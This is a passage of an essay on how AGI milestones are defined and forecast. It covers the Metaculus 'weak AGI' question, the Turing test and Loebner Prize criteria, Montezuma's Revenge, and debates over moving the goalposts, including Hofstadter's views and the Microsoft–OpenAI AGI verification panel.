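It is less certain whether AI could learn the video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within a hundred hours of play. OpenAI's 2018 system trained on about two billion frames, or more than 9,000 hours at 60 frames a second. A recent model might need very little practice, because it can master an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer actions than most people take. But those games don't test reflexes, and *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

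Whether a system has passed the Turing test depends on how one interprets the requirements of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. Metaculus interprets the silver prize as requiring an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and online workers who mostly made small talk, so they don't fit that description. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail.

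When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025. Forecasters had brought the date forward by years in spring 2022, around the time of PaLM. One trader in the market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the criteria included a video game and required a single system. In July 2026, after the expected date had passed, Metaculus showed a new date of 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

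The forecast date thus slipped by nearly three years while models became far more capable. This may be partly because early forecasters were too optimistic. It is surely also because the question requires an announcement as well as an ability. Someone has to assemble expert judges, set up an old video game and check the training data, and AI companies have little reason to bother now that they compete on harder tests. Combining tests also delays the date. If each of the four results had an independent 90% chance of appearing by a certain day, the chance of having all four would be only 66%.

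Years ago, models reached the threshold on the Winograd test, one of the two language tests in this question. The other test, an adversarial conversation, may be the last requirement to be met. A forecaster who treated language as a single milestone would have had to choose which test to count.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that critics set tests and then dismiss them once a machine passes. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer says that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. According to the article, GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test in 2025 barely made the news. The article also reports Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, to reserve something for humans.

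In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. He had good reason to change his mind after Deep Blue succeeded at chess but could do nothing else. When a program passes a test, we may learn that the test measured less than we thought, and it would be a mistake to ignore that.

We can apply the same check to language. The tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o is evidence against the Turing test whether or not people want to feel special. Critics who cite such results are revising a measurement.

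The charge is much fairer when the new standard would exclude most people. Riley's demand for a scientific revolution is one such standard. Scientific American mocks the idea that being human means solving doctoral-level mathematics, writing prizewinning fiction and making a fortune on the stock market. Someone may reasonably want machines to do all this, but it isn't a test of human-level intelligence.

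Anyone who counted the clumsy chatbots of the 1990s as evidence against machine intelligence has to count fluent ones as at least some evidence for it. Critics can still give failures much more weight than successes without being inconsistent, because a pass is much weaker evidence than a fail once developers train for the test.

These disputes now have financial consequences. Scientific American reports that in October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have a panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, which affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The panel will have to decide which tasks and which people set the standard, a difficulty that IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* also describes. It could at least choose its tests before seeing the system, as Segersven and Henttonen recorded their prediction before their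 experiment.
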